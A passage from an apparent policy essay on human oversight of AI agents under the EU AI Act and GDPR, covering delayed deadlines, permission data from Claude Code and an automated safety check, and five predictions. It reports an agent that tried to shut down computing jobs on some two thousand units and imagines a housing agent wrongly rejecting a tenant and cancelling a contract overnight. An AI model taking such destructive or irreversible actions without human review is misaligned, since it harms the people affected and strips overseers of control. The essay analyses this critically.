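The draft leaves a gap for reviews. Software that handles complaints about a refused loan is not high-risk under the credit category, provided it does not reassess the applicant's creditworthiness. So the AI Act might require human oversight of the system that scored the applicant but not of the one that receives her request for review. The GDPR still requires a human to deal with the request if it falls under Article 22(3).

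### Deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028

The EU changed the timetable shortly before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

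In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a fair reason to delay, since providers can hardly follow unfinished standards. Critics see a bad precedent. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) argues that companies have learned they can wait until a rule is about to start and then call it too difficult.

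It is unclear when people can first use Article 86. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments postpone sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. It may therefore already formally apply. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk has been postponed, so a company could argue that it does not have to explain its decisions yet.

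Systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Replacing the AI model underlying an older agent could bring the agent under the rules, if the replacement counts as a significant change in design.

### How agents get permission

An agent's user typically gives permission in stages. She accepts the terms of service when she signs up, then connects accounts such as her email, which lets the agent do some or all of what she can do in them. After that, the agent may ask before each action, or she may approve a whole class of actions in advance. The people the agent emails have usually not agreed to any of this.

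The best figures on how users handle these choices come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing and running software, approved 97% of its requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these requests entirely, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands in advance, often so broadly that the agent could run almost anything.

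New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a February 2026 Anthropic study. More experienced users gave it more freedom.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

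An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers worked in a test environment and may have been more careless there than with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions.

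The company made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a workplace, an administrator can set the default for everyone, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees.

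### Five predictions

The earlier cases are weak evidence for forecasting, partly because none clearly involved an agent that could choose its own steps. But they do show how companies respond when human review is expensive, and agents make it more expensive by acting more often. The table gives five predictions for the period through 2030.

| Prediction | Strength of the inference | What would refute it |
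|---|---|---|
| Companies seek consent at sign-up instead of before each serious act | Strong for agents' users, weak for other people | Most major agents ask again before serious acts, and users cannot switch this off |
| Companies argue that step-by-step approval defeats the purpose of the contract | Moderate | Fewer than three of the first ten companies in published cases make the argument |
| Human review mostly comes after an act that nobody can fully undo | Strong for review on request | Company records show that most reviews come while the outcome is still open |
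| Model maker, operator and user each say another is responsible | Strong for disputes, moderate for lasting gaps | In most early cases, one company explains and corrects the decision without disputing its role |
| Penalties arrive after the company has retired the system | Moderate | Most first fines or orders concern a version still in use |

**Consent at sign-up.** Every request for permission interrupts the user, so providers and users both have reasons to settle permissions in advance. The programmers who set standing rules already do this. It is less certain that companies will get advance consent from the people an agent decides about. A letting website could add a clause on automated decisions to its account terms, much as the Mevaluate association wanted its members to do in their contracts. Such a clause could work in South Korea but would probably fail the EU's conditions for consent.

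**The purpose of the contract.** The Austrian authority accepted that an energy supplier could not reasonably employ about 18 people to check applications. The provider of an AI agent can also argue that its customers are paying for the agent to act without asking them. Someone who wants an agent to rebook cancelled flights at night gains little if it has to wake her for approval. The EU member states' draft recital, under which automation can be necessary even if a human could decide, would support this argument.

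But anyone making this argument can easily confuse the contract to buy the agent with the contract Article 22's exemption concerns, which is between the controller and the person affected. A prospective tenant has not bought the landlord's agent, and the agent's convenience for the landlord does not make it necessary for the lease. The AI Act has no necessity test, so an argument under it would have to be about what oversight is "commensurate" or "proportionate". Not every provider will push the argument far, either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

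Review after the fact can come too late. The Austrian energy customer had already signed with a competitor when the supplier offered him a new contract. Agents could make this problem worse, because one decision leads straight to the next. By the time a person reviews a rejection, the agent may have given the place to someone else, cancelled a booking and notified other people.

Technical checks can prevent some of this. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and in one case it stopped Claude from shutting down computing jobs across roughly two thousand units. But the examples Anthropic gives are mostly of harm to the user or the user's company. Judged by that kind of harm, a polite rejection email looks routine compared with deleting a database, even if the recipient loses a home because of it.

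Credit scoring divided responsibility between the agency and the lender. An AI agent can divide it among a model maker, a company that builds and operates the agent, and a user who instructs it. The AI Act partly settles who is responsible. Under the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, and so take on design duties for software it cannot redesign.

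Supervision is also divided. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for most of the organisations that use these systems. The AI Office has up to four months just to say whether it will act on a national authority's request about such a system. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Disputes over roles therefore seem very likely, but the Court of Justice could close most of the gap here, as it did between scorers and lenders.

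**Late penalties.** Uber's fine came about four years after the conduct ended, and Gilbert (2026), in *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*, describes Uber's planned appeal as concerning "historic practices". An investigation that began on the first day of the Annex III rules and took as long as Uber's would end in April 2033. Agents change much faster than that. When Anthropic published a comparison of agents in August 2026, it used versions from mid-July and noted that an update OpenAI had released the week before publication could change the results.

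The Foodinho case is the best evidence against this prediction, because the company's second penalty concerned a system still in use. The Austrian authority also decided the energy case within two years. But an agent may be replaced in that time, and an order to fix a version that no longer exists does little.

### A tenant and a supplier, overnight

Suppose that in early 2028 a property company in Rotterdam uses a general-purpose agent to manage 400 apartments. A manager has told it to reject applicants with credit scores below a certain level. At 2:10 one morning it rejects a nurse whose score is low because of a phone bill left unpaid by the previous tenant at her address. It offers the apartment to the next applicant, who signs at 7:30, before the first employee arrives at nine. The same night it cancels the company's cleaning contract because it mistook a corrected invoice for double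 billing.

The nurse is in a fairly strong legal position. The manager's rule does not count as a human decision about her, just as Foodinho's choice of weights did not count as one about its couriers. The company will probably claim the contract exemption, but on the strict reading it should lose, since an employee could have looked at her application at nine. The staff time needed is also a poor excuse. If 80 apartments become free in a year and each attracts 30 unsuccessful applicants, spending ten minutes reviewing each rejection would take 400 hours, about a quarter of a full-time job.

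If the exemption does apply, she can ask for a person to review the decision, prove that the bill is not hers and have the rejection reversed, but she still won't get this apartment. A company that took her seriously could offer her the next one, though Article 22(3) does not require that.

The agent is high-risk under the AI Act because the Commission's draft counts housing as an essential service and covers systems that assess people's credit to decide who gets access to it. The property company needs a trained overseer and must explain the rejection. It may also have become the provider, if the agent's maker had clearly and consistently excluded tenant screening. None of this establishes that someone had to be supervising the agent at 2:10. The overseer can stop the agent at nine, but doing so does not recall a sent email or cancel a signed lease.

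The cleaner's options depend on whether she contracts as a limited company or as a self-employed person. Article 22 protects only people, so a company would have to rely on its contract and the ordinary courts. A system that assesses only companies also falls outside the AI Act's credit category. If she is self-employed and this is her main client, the cancellation probably affects her significantly, and the property company would struggle to show that ending her contract by software was necessary to perform it. The AI Act might then cover the agent too, under its category for managing work relationships.

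The cancelled cleaning contract is also the easier of the two mistakes to repair. An employee can call at nine, apologise and restore it, provided the cleaner has not already taken other work. In the nurse's case, the company would have needed an agent that prepares rejections at night and holds them until a person has checked them. This would have meant a delay of about seven hours on a lease that may run for years.

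### Why agents may turn out differently

The AI Act's oversight mandates govern how systems are designed, so they also protect the many people who do not know they can ask for a human. An overseer who notices that an agent has rejected every applicant from one street can help all of them, including those who would never have complained. Exemptions cannot remove this protection, and Article 22 offers nothing comparable. Because companies could partly avoid Article 22, its record may be a poor guide to how oversight mandates will work.

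The weakness of this argument is that a duty to supervise a system does not guarantee attention to any one case. The nurse's rejection would look normal on a dashboard. She needs someone to read her file, but the exemption lets the company postpone that, and the oversight mandate does not require it to happen sooner.

Uber and Foodinho lost partly because they could not show what their staff had done. Agents usually record their steps, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the AI Act's rule that providers must keep a high-risk system's logs when they control them. An investigator could see from these logs, for example, that the agent checked a score at 2:09 and sent the rejection a minute later, with no human in between. This could make investigations much faster and so weaken the prediction that penalties will come late. But providers must keep the logs for a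 minimum of only six months, and an investigator cannot tell from a log of the agent's actions whether a reviewer read the file or just clicked.

Anthropic's automated check was far better than people at catching dangerous commands. In sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was also less common with the automated check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. It would still make no sense to require human approval of each step if doing so makes the agent more dangerous.

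This does not mean that software should review the nurse's case. Experts can agree that a command deletes a database, but whether to accept a tenant with one disputed bill is partly a matter of judgement. An automated reviewer would repeat the mistake if it relied on the same credit file. Article 22(3) also requires human intervention, which a second program cannot provide, however accurate it is.

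In Anthropic's data, users who approved nearly all individual requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting a task. They may have rejected plans because they wanted something different, so the figure doesn't prove that they caught more mistakes. Still, people seem to engage more when an agent occasionally asks them about something they understand. The property company's manager might do better to ignore the agent's hundreds of small steps and review only its list of proposed rejections each morning.

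Human review that is available only on request now fails partly because few people ask for it. A rejected applicant's own AI agent could recognise an automated refusal, request an explanation, attach any missing document and ask for a human to review the decision. If this worked well, the people least familiar with their rights would gain the most.

If agents requested a review of every automated loan refusal, lenders would need about as many staff hours as they would to read every file beforehand, so the contract exemption would save little or no time. Some lenders might go back to having people decide first, while others would probably use software to answer the requests or dismiss them as abusive, as YouTube did with many complaints.

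There is little evidence yet of agents helping people in this way. Uber planned an AI assistant for its American drivers, which a British gig workers' group called "damaging and disturbing" (Gilbert, 2026, *Uber and gig workers’ rights group clash over AI agent pilot*). The assistant is part of Uber's own app, so a suspended driver who wanted to challenge the company would have more reason to trust an agent that the driver or a union controlled.
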